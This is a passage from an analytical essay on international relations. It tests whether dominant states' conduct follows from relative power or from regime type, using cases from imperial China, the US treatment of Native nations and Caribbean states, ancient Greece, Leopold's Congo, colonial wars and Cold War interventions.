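Thirty years later the same emperor treated Vietnam differently. In 1788 he sent troops to restore the Lê, whom rebels had overthrown. He had no interest in taking territory, according to a historian whom Kang and colleagues cite. When the rebels drove his army out, he accepted their apologies and tribute and made peace. Hui notes that Chinese records mention an army of 8,000, of whom about 5,000 returned, while Vietnamese records put the army at 200,000.

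Qianlong ruled the same empire in both cases, and it was far stronger than either opponent. Kang would explain the contrast by culture, since of the two only Vietnam shared China's Confucian ideas. A realist would explain it by threat, since only the Dzungars had been a dangerous rival for decades. Both descriptions are accurate, but the peoples who shared China's culture were mostly also the ones who threatened it least, so we cannot use this record to separate the two explanations. Hui adds that the cultural line is hard to draw. For example, Kang's list of wars treats the Manchus as nomads until they conquered China and as Chinese afterwards.

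### Tradition or calculation

Scholars who see power politics behind China's Confucian language disagree about where it came from. Johnston (1995), in *Cultural Realism*, found that the Chinese military classics generally preferred force to conciliation, and that Ming officials argued the same way about the Mongols. He sees hard-headed policy as a Chinese tradition. Wang (2011), in *Harmony and War*, thinks that Chinese governments based their policy on how strong they were compared with their opponents. If Johnston is right, a state with another tradition might have behaved differently in China's place, whereas on Wang's account it would have behaved much the same.

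The decline of the Ming is a good test of Wang's view, because the dynasty and its official beliefs stayed the same while its power fell. The record broadly fits. Yongle took the offensive, the Ming were mainly on the defensive from 1450, and in the later sixteenth century they came to terms with the Mongols. But the Strategic Studies Quarterly reviewer points out that the Ming took over twenty years to give up their defensive strategy after their power had reached its lowest point, and launched ten offensive campaigns in that time. Three emperors and many of their advisers evidently considered things other than the balance of power.

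In the late 1540s the Ming court decided to attack the Mongols, although it was too weak to expect much success. The decision was partly ideological, resting on the belief that China was morally superior to its neighbours and could not tolerate "barbarian" control of land that had once been Chinese. Wang grants that culture matters but denies that it outweighs power when governments plan strategy. People who cite Confucian culture as a reason to expect restraint rarely mention this case, in which tradition helped make a state more aggressive.

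In *Chinese Hegemony*, Zhang sees Confucian ideas as a gentler influence. He describes an "expressive" strategy, which valued a proper relationship with other countries for its own sake, as an essential feature of early Ming dealings with Korea, Japan and the Mongols. China was at its strongest then, so his account is consistent with the view that a state's own values matter most when nobody constrains it, although China also conquered Vietnam in the same years.

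### Treaties with Native nations

The United States once needed treaties with its Native neighbours more than they did. According to Plains Humanities, a reference site on the American Great Plains, governments negotiated because they lacked the military power to defeat the Native nations. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Delaware, Shawnee and several others had formed an alliance. The American army even evicted settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to Native nations, because the government feared a war, but more settlers kept coming.

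After 1812 the balance of population shifted towards the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land. Poverty and pressure from settlers left Native nations with little choice but to sell. American negotiators often obtained consent only by fraud and duress.

Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, measured this change in about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. He used software to compare their wording and, with well-understood treaties as a guide, scored each document by how harsh its terms were for the tribe that signed it. He could then see when the average treaty became harsher and compare that date with changes in power and in American institutions.

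In 1871, the president lost the right to negotiate treaties with Native nations, and the House of Representatives gained a say in future agreements. Spirling finds little sign that this institutional change altered the terms Native nations received. The terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He concludes that specific institutional arrangements make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

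This is some of the best evidence that a state's position determines how it behaves, because it compares the effects of a change in power and a change in institutions within one country, using hundreds of observations. The result is also what the bargaining model predicts.

But the reform of 1871 was small. It moved authority from one elected part of the government to another, and few Native people could vote for either. We can infer little from it about how an autocracy would have behaved, or a democracy in which the people losing their land could vote. The 1820s are also hard to interpret, because greater power and a broader democracy both pushed in the same direction. As American power grew, states were giving the vote to more white men, many of whom wanted land, and in 1828 the voters elected Andrew Jackson, who had made his name partly in wars against Native nations.

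Domestic opposition nearly made a difference even when the imbalance of power was very large. In 1830 the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act by only a few votes, preparing the way for moving eastern tribes beyond the Mississippi. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the federal government still removed most of the Cherokees in 1838. A few different votes in the House might have delayed removal, so the imbalance of power alone did not make the outcome certain. The case also shows that a democracy's courts may offer outsiders little protection if the government does not enforce the courts' rulings.

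Treaty texts record what the tribes agreed to give up, but not whether the government delivered what it had promised in return, and Spirling notes that it did not always do so. American Indian Magazine's *1871* reports that Congress promised that year to honour about 368 treaties that the United States had ratified since 1778, but declared that it would no longer recognise any tribe as an independent nation. One of those treaties, from 1868, had guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakotas. Prospectors later found gold, and in 1877 the Lakotas surrendered the hills in what Plains Humanities calls a notable example of manipulation.

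### The Caribbean from 1823 to 1934

In 1823 President James Monroe warned European governments not to found new colonies in the Americas. The United States could not enforce the warning alone, and ten years later it did nothing when Britain took control of the Falkland Islands. By 1898 the country had a modern fleet and the world's largest industrial economy. It defeated Spain within months and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

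When Congress authorised war with Spain, it declared that the United States did not intend to rule Cuba. The United States formally kept this promise by withdrawing its troops in 1902, but it first required Cuba to accept the Platt Amendment, which gave the United States a right to intervene there. The promise probably still saved Cuba from annexation, since the United States kept Puerto Rico, to which Congress had promised nothing.

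In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt extended Monroe's doctrine by claiming that the United States could act as an international police force in the hemisphere when its neighbours misgoverned themselves or failed to meet their obligations. This became known as the Roosevelt Corollary. British, German and Italian ships had blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts in the winter of 1902–03, and Roosevelt wanted to remove the excuse for such interventions. American troops later occupied Nicaragua, Haiti and the Dominican Republic, each for years.

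Up to this point, the history supports the claim about power. American leaders had wanted to keep Europeans out of the region since the 1820s. As the United States grew more powerful, they began to act on that wish and then to control the region themselves, while the political system stayed much the same.

The 1930s fit the claim less well, because American policy softened while the United States still dominated the Caribbean. The last marines left Nicaragua in January 1933. In March Franklin Roosevelt announced what became the Good Neighbor policy, and in December his government signed a convention under which no state had the right to intervene in another's affairs. In 1934 it gave up its rights under the Platt Amendment and withdrew from Haiti.

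Herbert Hoover had already begun the withdrawals before Franklin Roosevelt took office, so the change of president cannot be the whole explanation. Roosevelt also had not always opposed intervention. As a candidate for vice-president in 1920, he boasted that he had written Haiti's constitution himself while the marines occupied the country.

After the First World War, the danger that Theodore Roosevelt had cited was largely gone, since no European navy was likely to seize a Caribbean port to collect debts. Occupation had also proved expensive. A guerrilla war in Nicaragua had gone on for years without a decisive result, and the Depression made every foreign commitment harder to justify. Latin American governments had objected strongly to intervention, and Washington wanted their trade and cooperation. In the inequality above, both g and t had risen.

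The United States had also found cheaper ways to protect its interests than occupation. It left behind local forces that it had trained, and commanders of two of them, Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic and Anastasio Somoza in Nicaragua, became dictators friendly to Washington. People in both countries were still ruled by force after the American occupations ended.

Incentives therefore explain the Good Neighbor policy quite well, if they include the danger from outside and the burden of controlling other countries as well as the size of the American lead. This explanation is stronger if someone could have made it in advance, and an observer in 1904 who believed Theodore Roosevelt's stated reasons for intervention could have predicted that it would decline if the European threat disappeared. That observer would also have expected intervention to return with a new rival, as it did during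 the Cold War. A principled rejection of intervention would explain the withdrawals but not the return.

### The United States without a rival

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States lost the only rival that could match it. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that this should make the world more peaceful. He reasoned that no other state could hope to win a long contest with the United States, so most would side with it, and that it could settle other states' quarrels.

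Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that a war between great powers is impossible when there is only one, but expects the sole great power to fight weaker states. During the Cold War, a small country in a dispute with one superpower could often turn to the other for protection. The dispute then became a confrontation between the superpowers, which gave both a reason for caution. In a unipolar world, no such protector exists. A small country that distrusts the dominant state has to accept its position or arm itself, and the dominant state may attack to stop it from arming.

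Monteiro distinguishes three strategies for a dominant state. In "defensive dominance", it tries to keep borders, alliances and the distribution of power as they are. In "offensive dominance", it tries to change at least one of them in its own favour. Either strategy is likely to lead to war with small states that resist. The third strategy is to disengage, in which case the wars will be between other countries. His theory doesn't predict which strategy a state will choose. He thinks the structure of the international system creates incentives, but governments make the decision.

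His figures run from 1816 to 2011. The first column covers the period when the world had several great powers.

| | 1816–1945 | 1946–1989 | 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Chance per year that a great power entered a war | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The last column covers only the United States, which fought in Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003. Monteiro adds that this record is puzzling for anyone who expects democracies to settle disputes peacefully or fight shorter wars, because the only great power was a democracy and the world had more democracies than ever before.

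Comparing the United States with its own past gives a similar result. Monteiro counts 46 years of war from 1776 to 2011, 13 of them after 1989. The country was therefore at war for 33 of its first 214 years, or about 15%, compared with 59% of the years since. The 15% figure is too low, though, because 33 years cannot include the long series of wars against Native nations.

Eleven of those 13 years at war were consecutive, starting in 2001. From 1990 to 2000 the United States was at war in two years out of eleven, or 18%, the same as the average for great powers before 1945. The country was dominant in both periods, so dominance alone can't account for the difference. Monteiro says the period is too short to test his theory, and four wars are very few to base a rate on.

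The United States also followed different policies in different regions at the same time. By Monteiro's account, it defended the status quo everywhere in the 1990s except in Africa, from which it largely disengaged after leaving Somalia in 1994. Between late 2001 and 2005 it overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but continued to defend the status quo in Europe and East Asia.

Strategic position explains part of this difference. Iraq in 2003 had no nuclear weapons and no protector, so it could not deter an invasion, whereas North Korea had a large army within range of Seoul. But Iraq had been just as vulnerable in the 1990s, when the United States contained it with sanctions, patrols and air strikes. American power made the invasion possible, but the invasion also required the fear and the ambition to spread democracy that followed the attacks of September 2001.

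Many American allies could not have deterred the United States. Monteiro counts every nuclear-armed state as able to deter an attack, which leaves Germany, Japan and Canada among those that could not. The United States did not try to conquer them or take their resources. It gave up little by this restraint, because these countries already traded with it and several let it use bases. Conquest would have ended profitable trade and been very expensive.

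The Philippines offer a slightly better test, because the United States gave something up there. In 1991 the Philippine Senate refused to extend the American lease on the naval base at Subic Bay, one of the largest the United States had overseas, and American forces left the following year. Ninety years earlier the United States had fought a long war to take control of the country. It was far more powerful in 1992 and behaved much more gently. Respect for an elected government and a former colony's independence may have been part of the reason. But the base was also less valuable without a Soviet fleet to watch, and a volcanic eruption had recently wrecked the nearby air base, so the United States gave up less than it would have ten years earlier.

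Monteiro's theory applies only while other states keep real freedom of action. If the dominant state could control the external behaviour of all the others, he would no longer call the system unipolar, and his argument about small states that arm and resist would not apply. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might fight fewer wars than the United States did after 1991, because no other state could resist it.

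### What changed at each turning point

The table sets the main changes in conduct beside what had happened to power and politics shortly before.

| Turning point | Power relative to the other side | Politics at home | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, 1127 | Fell sharply | Same dynasty | Accepted a vassal's rank |
| Ming, 1407 | Little change | New emperor since 1402 | Annexed Vietnam |
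| Ming, 1427 | Little change | New emperor since 1425 | Gave up Vietnam |
| United States, 1820s | Rose | More white men could vote | Imposed harsher treaties |
| United States, 1871 | Already overwhelming | House gained a say | Changed little |
| United States, 1898 | Had risen for decades | Little change | Took overseas territory |
| United States, early 1930s | Little change | Depression and a new president | Ended occupations |
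| United States, 2001–03 | Little change | New president in 2001 | Invaded two countries |

A shift in power came before three of the changes, and each time conduct moved in the expected direction. No state here became much stronger and then consistently asked less of the same neighbour. That supports the weak form of the claim. The strong form has less support, because in four rows conduct changed a great deal while relative power stayed about the same. A defender of the strong form can explain some of these changes by the burden of keeping control or by danger from outside, as with Vietnam in 1427 and the Caribbean in the 1930s. The annexation of Vietnam and the invasion of Iraq are harder to explain, since other leaders with similar power had chosen differently only a few years earlier.

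A new leader had recently taken office in all four of those rows. This suggests that leaders matter, but each also faced a new event that could also explain the change in policy, such as an ambush, a military defeat, an economic collapse or a terrorist attack. Leaders also change often, so there were many other years with a new leader and no great change of policy.

The comparison reveals little about the effect of regime type, which hardly varies in the table. China was an autocracy throughout and the United States had an elected government. Only the reform of 1871 changed who made decisions without a change in power. The Chinese premier Zhou Enlai did use regime type to predict how China would behave. Hui recounts that he told Henry Kissinger in 1971 that China had an expansionist past and had committed aggression against Vietnam, Burma and Korea, but that its socialist system ruled this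 out in future. But China attacked Vietnam in 1979, under the same ruling party.

Ideas explain who suffers better than they explain when. Chinese officials treated settled Confucian kingdoms as members of a common order and steppe peoples as outsiders, and Americans who took pride in their own independence denied it to Native nations. These distinctions lasted through large changes in power, so this part of a state's record might still be informative after it becomes dominant. They are not permanent, however. Before 1368, China repeatedly invaded the Korean and Vietnamese neighbours that it later left mostly alone.

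## Democracies and autocracies in the same dominant position

Comparing how democracies and autocracies used similar advantages in power is a better way to judge how much regime type matters than following China or the United States over time. Each country's history shows what it did as its power changed, but its political system varied too little to show the effect of regime type.

Democracies and autocracies can never be matched exactly, partly because "democracy" means different things in different cases. Only male citizens could vote in ancient Athens, and Britain in 1900 excluded all women and many men. Two regimes may also begin a cruel policy equally readily but differ in how soon they end it, so it helps to compare both decisions.

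### Athens and Sparta

The Peloponnesian War (431–404 BCE) set Athens, a democracy that ruled many islands and coastal cities, against Sparta, an oligarchy with the best army in Greece. In 416 BCE, during a truce between them, Athens sent more than 3,000 soldiers to the neutral island of Melos. Bosworth, in *Athens and Melos*, estimates that the island's whole population was not much larger. The Athenians offered to let the Melians keep their land if they became allies and paid tribute. The Melians asked to stay neutral, and the Athenians besieged them until they surrendered unconditionally that winter. The Athenians then killed the men they had captured and sold the women and children as slaves.

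According to Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, Athenian envoys told the Melians that anybody else, "having the same power as we have, would do the same as we do." This is one of the oldest versions of the claim that a state's position determines how it behaves. The envoys also said that if Athens left a weak island independent, Athens's subjects would think it was afraid. Bosworth cautions that the dialogue is not a verbatim record. He doubts that Melos was a threat in peacetime and thinks the real motive was to expand the empire. The envoys also had a reason to claim that anyone would behave as they did, since it excused them.

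Sparta had already done something similar in 427 BCE, when the small city of Plataea, an ally of Athens, surrendered to a Spartan army after a long siege. Spartan judges asked each prisoner whether he had done Sparta or its allies any service in the war, and had him killed when he said no. At least 200 Plataeans and 25 Athenians died. Thucydides thinks the Spartans did this mainly to please Thebes, a useful ally that hated Plataea. Four years earlier, the Plataeans had executed 180 Theban captives.

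Athens, a democracy, and Sparta, an oligarchy, both killed men who had surrendered, and both had a strategic reason. This favours the view that regime type makes little difference, although Sparta acted during a war and Athens did not.

Democratic Athens ordered a massacre at Mytilene, then reversed its decision. Mytilene, the chief city of the island of Lesbos, had revolted against Athens and surrendered in 427 BCE. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all its men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many citizens regretted the cruelty of the decision, and envoys from Mytilene and their Athenian friends persuaded officials to reopen the question. Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, complained that a democracy was incapable of ruling an empire. His opponent Diodotus won the second vote by a narrow margin, and a second ship reached Lesbos just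 in time to prevent the massacre.

In Thucydides' account, Diodotus told the assembly to ignore pity and consider only what was useful to Athens. He argued that rebels who expected to die whatever they did would hold out to the end, leaving Athens to capture ruined cities that could pay nothing. He also thought the common people in most cities favoured Athens and would stop doing so if it killed them along with the nobles who led revolts. The settlement that followed was harsh. Athens executed just over a thousand men as ringleaders and divided most of the farmland on Lesbos into 3,000 plots. Because Athens had spared the other Lesbians, they could go on farming the land and pay rent to Athenians for 2,700 of the plots. The rent came to 540,000 drachmas a year, when a skilled worker earned about one drachma a day.

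Athens held the same strategic position on both days, so position cannot explain why the assembly voted for the massacre on the first day and against it on the second. The openness of the system evidently helped to reverse the decision. Foreigners could lobby Athenian officials, which is one of the advantages Ikenberry sees in democracies, and the citizens could vote again. But the same assembly had ordered the massacre. It later decided the fate of Melos, and Athens also killed the men of Scione after that city revolted. Democracy gave the weaker side a chance of a second hearing, but it did not make mercy likely.

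When Athens surrendered in 404 BCE, its people expected to suffer what they had done to Melos. Sparta could have enslaved them all. Bosworth thinks the Athenians' reputation saved them, no doubt along with the difficulty of enslaving so many people. Sparta may also have wanted to keep Athens as a counterweight to Thebes. It installed a small group of oligarchs, whose rule was bloody but soon collapsed. Sparta, an oligarchy, treated a helpless enemy better than democratic Athens had treated Melos, so the Greek cases do not show that either kind of regime treats the defeated better.

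### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II ruled under two sets of institutions, which allows a better-controlled comparison. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909 and owned the Congo Free State as his personal property from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment because Leopold's character, culture and past were the same in both places.

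In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament and ministers who depended on voters. Only 137,000 of nearly six million people could vote when he took the throne, but this was still unusually democratic for Europe. He backed public works to relieve unemployment. In 1889 he also backed a law that barred children under twelve from working and limited older children to a twelve-hour day.

In the Congo, Leopold II depended on a small armed force, the Force Publique. Its men received low wages and large commissions, so they earned more by delivering more ivory and rubber. They beat, maimed and killed people who missed their quotas. They also cut off hands as proof that they had killed rebels, and some took hands from people who had not rebelled. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed. Historians dispute the number, because nobody had counted the population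 beforehand and disease caused many of the deaths.

Bueno de Mesquita uses selectorate theory to explain why Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo so differently. Leopold needed the support of many Belgians but of almost no Congolese. However, the Belgians were also white, like him, and could strike, protest or remove him, while the Congolese faced modern rifles. The contrast could therefore also reflect his racial prejudice or differences in his subjects' power to resist.

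Bueno de Mesquita uses the case of Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the independent Congo from 1965 to 1997, to separate the effect of institutions from that of racism. Mobutu was Congolese, but he also depended on a small group of supporters, stole on an enormous scale and killed many of his people. Incomes under him were below the African average, and torture was more common than average. Racism was therefore not necessary for a ruler to plunder the Congo. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of power, since most of Mobutu's subjects could not resist him either.

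Belgium's takeover of the Congo in 1908 is a better test, because the people changed rulers without becoming stronger or gaining the vote.

| Comparison | Institutions that bound the ruler | Ruler and subjects of the same race | Subjects' power to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold in Belgium and in the Congo | Different | Only in Belgium | Much greater in Belgium |
| Leopold and Mobutu in the Congo | Similarly weak | Only under Mobutu | Low under both |
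| The Congo before and after 1908 | Stronger after 1908 | Neither before nor after | Low before and after |

Bueno de Mesquita judges that the Belgian government ruled the Congo badly but much better than Leopold had. Having a parliament in charge greatly reduced the number of deaths but did much less to make the Congolese free. The law under which the government took over made a minister answerable to parliament and forbade officials to force people to work for private companies. Over the next few years the government ended most of the rubber system and let the Congolese sell what they gathered. Officials still forced men to work in mines and on roads, and from 1917 they made villagers grow cotton. No Congolese voted in an election until 1957.

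Some of that improvement might have come anyway. Rubber prices fell after 1910 as plantations in Asia began to produce, so terror in the Congo became less profitable. The parliament was also slow to respond. Missionaries had reported atrocities since the 1890s, and Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships brought rubber out of the Congo and took back little except weapons. He and others campaigned for years, mainly in Britain, before Belgium acted.

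Institutions and power are also hard to treat as rival explanations, because a large enough advantage may let a ruler escape the institutions that would have restrained him. Selectorate theory holds that rulers who can choose their institutions will depend on as few people as possible. Leopold inherited a constitution in Belgium, but he could choose his institutions in the Congo because nobody there could stop him. If the theory is right, democracy protects foreigners only if the dominant state's own citizens can keep control of what it does abroad.

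### Colonial wars, parliaments and newspapers

Belgium's parliament acted after the worst was over. Four colonial wars show how much other parliaments and newspapers could do while the killing was going on. In each war, a European state was far stronger than the people it fought, at least in open battle.

Britain fought two small republics of Boers, settlers of mostly Dutch descent, in South Africa from 1899 to 1902. To cut Boer fighters off from supplies, the army burned farms and put civilians in camps. About 28,000 Boers died there, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. Germany also used camps in South West Africa, now Namibia, after the Herero and then the Nama rebelled in 1904. In a review of Jonas Kreienbaum's *A Sad Fiasco*, which compares the two systems, Hyslop (2023) agrees with Kreienbaum that the British did not intend to exterminate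 the Boers, and that most of the early deaths resulted from neglect and poor supplies under the army. Death rates fell sharply after civilian officials took charge.

Public criticism had much to do with this. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse visited the camps and published a report in June 1901. Liberal politicians took up her criticisms, and the government sent a commission of women to inspect the camps. Conditions improved within about six months, but most of the victims had already died by then. The commission did not inspect the camps for Black people, where the death rate peaked later. British voters and journalists paid attention mainly to white inmates, so the protection public debate provided depended on whom the public cared about.

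In South West Africa, the German commander, General Lothar von Trotha, announced that he would destroy the rebels with "absolute terrorism". According to an article in the London Review of Books, his troops drove Herero men, women and children into the desert in August 1904, and on 2 October he issued an order to exterminate them. Berlin revoked the order after about three months. The survivors were sent to camps, where prisoners died in great numbers. *Truth commission on German colonial rule in Namibia?* describes how the colonial government confiscated all Herero and Nama land.

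According to the London Review of Books article *Gruesomeness is my policy*, German politicians also objected. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow called the action against the Herero un-Christian and warned that it would damage Germany's reputation, and Social Democrats and Catholic politicians condemned it openly. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, lost his post after protesting, but his argument that the Herero would be useful as labourers won support. Like Diodotus, he saved lives by appealing to self-interest, though the survivors again suffered heavily.

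Hyslop thinks public scrutiny restrained the British and that Germany lacked this constraint. But whom the army obeyed mattered more than whether anyone spoke up. German men elected a parliament, the Reichstag, which could refuse money, but the chancellor and the generals answered to the emperor. When the Reichstag refused more money for the war in December 1906, Chancellor Bülow called an election, and the Social Democrats lost almost half their seats. British voters had re-elected their government in 1900, during the Boer War. Most voters in both countries did not punish a government for a brutal colonial war while soldiers were still fighting it.

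Shared methods also link the British and German cases. A German governor and one of the German commanders had visited the British camps, and German officials cited the camps as a precedent. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, argues that the empires had a common culture of colonial warfare. Isabel Hull instead stresses what was distinctive about the German army. HistoryNet's *Absolute Destruction*, a review of her book of that name, describes a military culture that was already beginning to get out of control in the Herero war. If she is right, Germany differed in having an army that few civilians could overrule, which is a narrower trait than autocracy.

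Hull and others also connect the killing in Africa with Nazi crimes a generation later. Kramer (2025) reports that the historian Jürgen Zimmerer saw the Herero genocide as a model for the Nazi war of extermination, while Dirk Moses treats Germany as an extreme example of something all European empires went through. The dispute matters a great deal for predicting a state's conduct from its past. Germany had been an empire, a republic and a dictatorship by 1941, so any continuity would mean that a pattern of conduct can outlast several political systems. But Belgium also had a terrible colonial record and did not go on to exterminate people in Europe.

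France's own regime changed several times while it ruled Algeria, and greater democracy in France gave more power to the settlers who wanted Algerian land. The monarchy invaded in 1830. Napoleon III, emperor until 1870, called himself emperor of the Arabs as well as of the French, and a decree of 1863 recognised tribes as owners of their land, although it also made the land easier to break up and sell. The elected republic that followed him gave settlers more influence, because they could vote for the French parliament and most Algerians could not. After a revolt in 1871 the republic seized a large area for settlers, and in 1881 it put Algerians under a separate penal code.

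In 1954 Algerian nationalists began a war for independence from France. The French National Assembly gave the government special powers in 1956 by a large majority, and the army used torture widely the following year. Newspapers and books exposed the torture, but the government seized some of these publications and did not stop it. The army also moved about two million Algerians into camps and guarded settlements. France changed its policy only after a revolt by settlers and officers in 1958 brought Charles de Gaulle to power. He offered Algerians self-determination in 1959, three-quarters of French voters approved in January 1961, and Algeria became independent in 1962. French democracy did end the war, but only after more than seven years and several hundred thousand Algerian deaths.

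Portugal was a dictatorship when rebels rose in Angola in 1961 and soon afterwards in Guinea and Mozambique. Censors kept most news of the fighting out of the papers. Soldiers massacred villagers at Wiriyamu in Mozambique in 1972, and *The Times* of London made the massacre widely known the next year. Voters could not end the wars through an election, and the fighting lasted thirteen years. In April 1974 Portuguese officers tired of fighting overthrew the government, and the new leaders soon gave up the colonies.

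Portugal, with about nine million people, lost more than 8,000 soldiers in its African colonial wars, or roughly nine for every 10,000 people. France, with 45 million, lost about 25,000 in Algeria, or between five and six for every 10,000. Portugal's dictatorship bore heavier losses relative to its population and fought for longer, as selectorate theory would predict, and gave up only when it lost the support of its army. The comparison suggests that voters shorten wars with heavy losses, but France had also recently lost another colonial war, in Indochina, and Portugal's rulers valued their empire more because their country was small.

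### Guatemala and Hungary, Santo Domingo and Prague

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each dominated smaller neighbours and feared that one might switch sides. Their leads over these neighbours and their reasons to worry were similar, so the comparison is closer than most of the colonial ones. In two pairs of cases, a superpower stopped a political change it disliked.

| Place and year | Whom the superpower acted against | What it did | What followed |
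|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1954 | Jacobo Árbenz, an elected president who was redistributing land | The CIA organised a few hundred exiles and some aircraft, and the army abandoned Árbenz | Military rule and, from 1960, civil war |
| Hungary, 1956 | Imre Nagy's government, which had promised multiparty elections | Soviet troops invaded, and about 2,500 Hungarians died | One-party rule, and the execution of Nagy in 1958 |
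| Dominican Republic, 1965 | Rebels trying to restore Juan Bosch, an elected president whom the army had overthrown | More than 20,000 American troops landed | An election in 1966, after which the troops left |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Alexander Dubček's communist government, which had relaxed censorship | Troops from five Warsaw Pact countries invaded | The end of the reforms, and Soviet troops until 1991 |

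The two governments justified their actions in similar ways. President Lyndon Johnson declared in 1965 that the United States would never again permit a communist government in the Western Hemisphere. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union claimed a right to act against what the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Brezhnev Doctrine, 1968* calls "anti-socialist forces". Both governments told smaller countries that their independence did not include the freedom to choose their political system. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued at the time that an independent Czechoslovakia was no more a physical threat to the Soviet Union than a socialist Guatemala had been to the United States. The Czechoslovak leader, Alexander Dubček, had called the Soviet alliance the alpha and omega of his foreign policy.

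The decisions to intervene fit the claim that states in similar positions act alike, but the two superpowers used different methods. The United States hid its part in the 1954 Guatemalan coup, which let it deny breaking its promises not to intervene and avoid a public argument at home. It landed troops openly in the Dominican Republic in 1965 but withdrew them within a year and a half, after an election. Juan Bosch, the ousted president, could run in that election, but violence against his supporters kept him from campaigning freely. Soviet troops, by contrast, stayed in Czechoslovakia for 23 years after the 1968 invasion.

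People in the American sphere did not always suffer less than people in the Soviet sphere. Guatemala's civil war killed about 200,000 people over 36 years. Government forces did most of the killing, and the United States had armed and trained them for much of that time. Hungary, after its first years of repression, became one of the less harsh communist states. A dominant democracy that rules through local soldiers may leave more people dead than a dictatorship that sends its own troops, even though it appears to have done less.

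Public debate in the United States had little effect on either decision. Voters could not object to the operation in Guatemala because they did not know about it. Senator William Fulbright, who led the Senate's foreign relations committee, criticised the landing in the Dominican Republic, but only months later, in September 1965. He accused the administration of sending marines to stop a revolution, not to save American lives as it had claimed. He kept his post, whereas Soviet police arrested a handful of people who protested in Red Square in 1968 against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Electoral pressure favoured intervention, since many Americans thought Johnson would suffer politically if he risked a second Cuba.

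Soviet leaders could change their minds as quickly as the Athenian assembly had, but they moved from restraint to force. On 30 October 1956 they agreed to negotiate the withdrawal of their troops from Hungary, and the next day they decided to invade. In between, they had seen reports that mobs were killing secret policemen in Budapest and that Britain and France had attacked Egypt, and they feared that giving way in Hungary after that attack would make them look weak. A structural explanation can account for part of the reversal, since these were new dangers, but the decision would have been hard to predict from it a day earlier.

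Foreign disapproval did not stop Soviet leaders from invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. Time's *A Doctrine for Domination* reports that they told the Czechoslovaks not to hope for help from outraged communist parties in the West, because socialism would have no chance there for the next thirty or forty years. Soviet leaders had little to gain from those parties' approval and so saw little reason to give anything up to keep it.

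Both superpowers also reused methods that had worked for them. The CIA partly modelled its failed 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba on its operation in Guatemala. In 1968, Soviet planners sent overwhelming force from the start because a smaller deployment had failed to calm Budapest in 1956. A state's record may therefore help predict the methods it will use to intervene, even if it is a poor guide to the timing.

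### Leaving an alliance

In March 1966 de Gaulle announced that France would withdraw its forces from NATO's joint command and told the allies to remove their troops and bases from France within about a year. The United States objected but complied, and NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. In 1956 Nagy had declared that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet tanks entered Budapest three days later. Together, the two cases look like clear evidence that a democracy treats its allies better.

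France and Hungary are a poor comparison, however. France stayed in the alliance and agreed to plan with NATO for a war, while Nagy wanted Hungary to be neutral. France also had its own nuclear weapons and no border with the Soviet bloc. Moscow had already decided to invade Hungary before Nagy renounced the Warsaw Pact, so his renunciation cannot have provoked the decision. The Soviet leaders were more afraid that the Communist Party was losing control.

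Soviet treatment of other allies supports this reading, because the Soviet Union could tolerate a disobedient ally if it still had a communist government. Albania stopped taking part in the Warsaw Pact in 1961 and formally left in 1968, and Romania refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union invaded neither country. Communists remained firmly in charge in both, and Albania was also hard to reach because Yugoslavia, which was not in the pact, lay in between.

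New Zealand is a better example of a weak ally than France. In 1984 its voters elected a government that refused to let in ships carrying nuclear weapons. The country had no nuclear weapons and no means of resisting the United States, yet the United States did nothing worse than suspend its promise to defend it. This suggests that American restraint did not depend only on the other side's strength, although New Zealand was so far from the Soviet Union that the United States lost little by holding back.

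### Fellow democracies and everyone else

France and New Zealand were both settled democracies, so the American treatment of them doesn't imply that a weak dictatorship could have expected the same. The Soviet Union showed no comparable respect for other communist governments, and it invaded two communist countries in the name of protecting communism. Having a political system similar to America's therefore gave some countries in the American sphere more room to disobey. This is a real difference between the American and Soviet regimes, and it counts against the strong form of the claim.

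Being elected did not guarantee good treatment from a stronger democracy. The United States helped overthrow Guatemala's president Árbenz, who had won an election, and intervened against Dominican rebels who wanted an elected president back. Older democracies were just as inconsistent. Athens attacked democratic Syracuse in 415 BCE, and Britain destroyed the Boer republics, whose governments were elected by their white men. In several of these cases the stronger side did not regard the weaker one as a proper democracy, or cared more about its land, gold or allies.

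Old, wealthy democracies also gave the United States little reason to interfere, because their elected governments were seldom hostile. A fair test would be an old, wealthy democracy whose voters chose a government that Washington believed was loyal to Moscow. Italy came close in 1948, though it was neither an old democracy nor a wealthy one. The Communists and their allies had a serious chance of winning the election, and the CIA secretly funded their opponents. The Communists lost, so the United States never had to decide whether to accept a Communist victory.

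## What the statistical studies of war and intervention find

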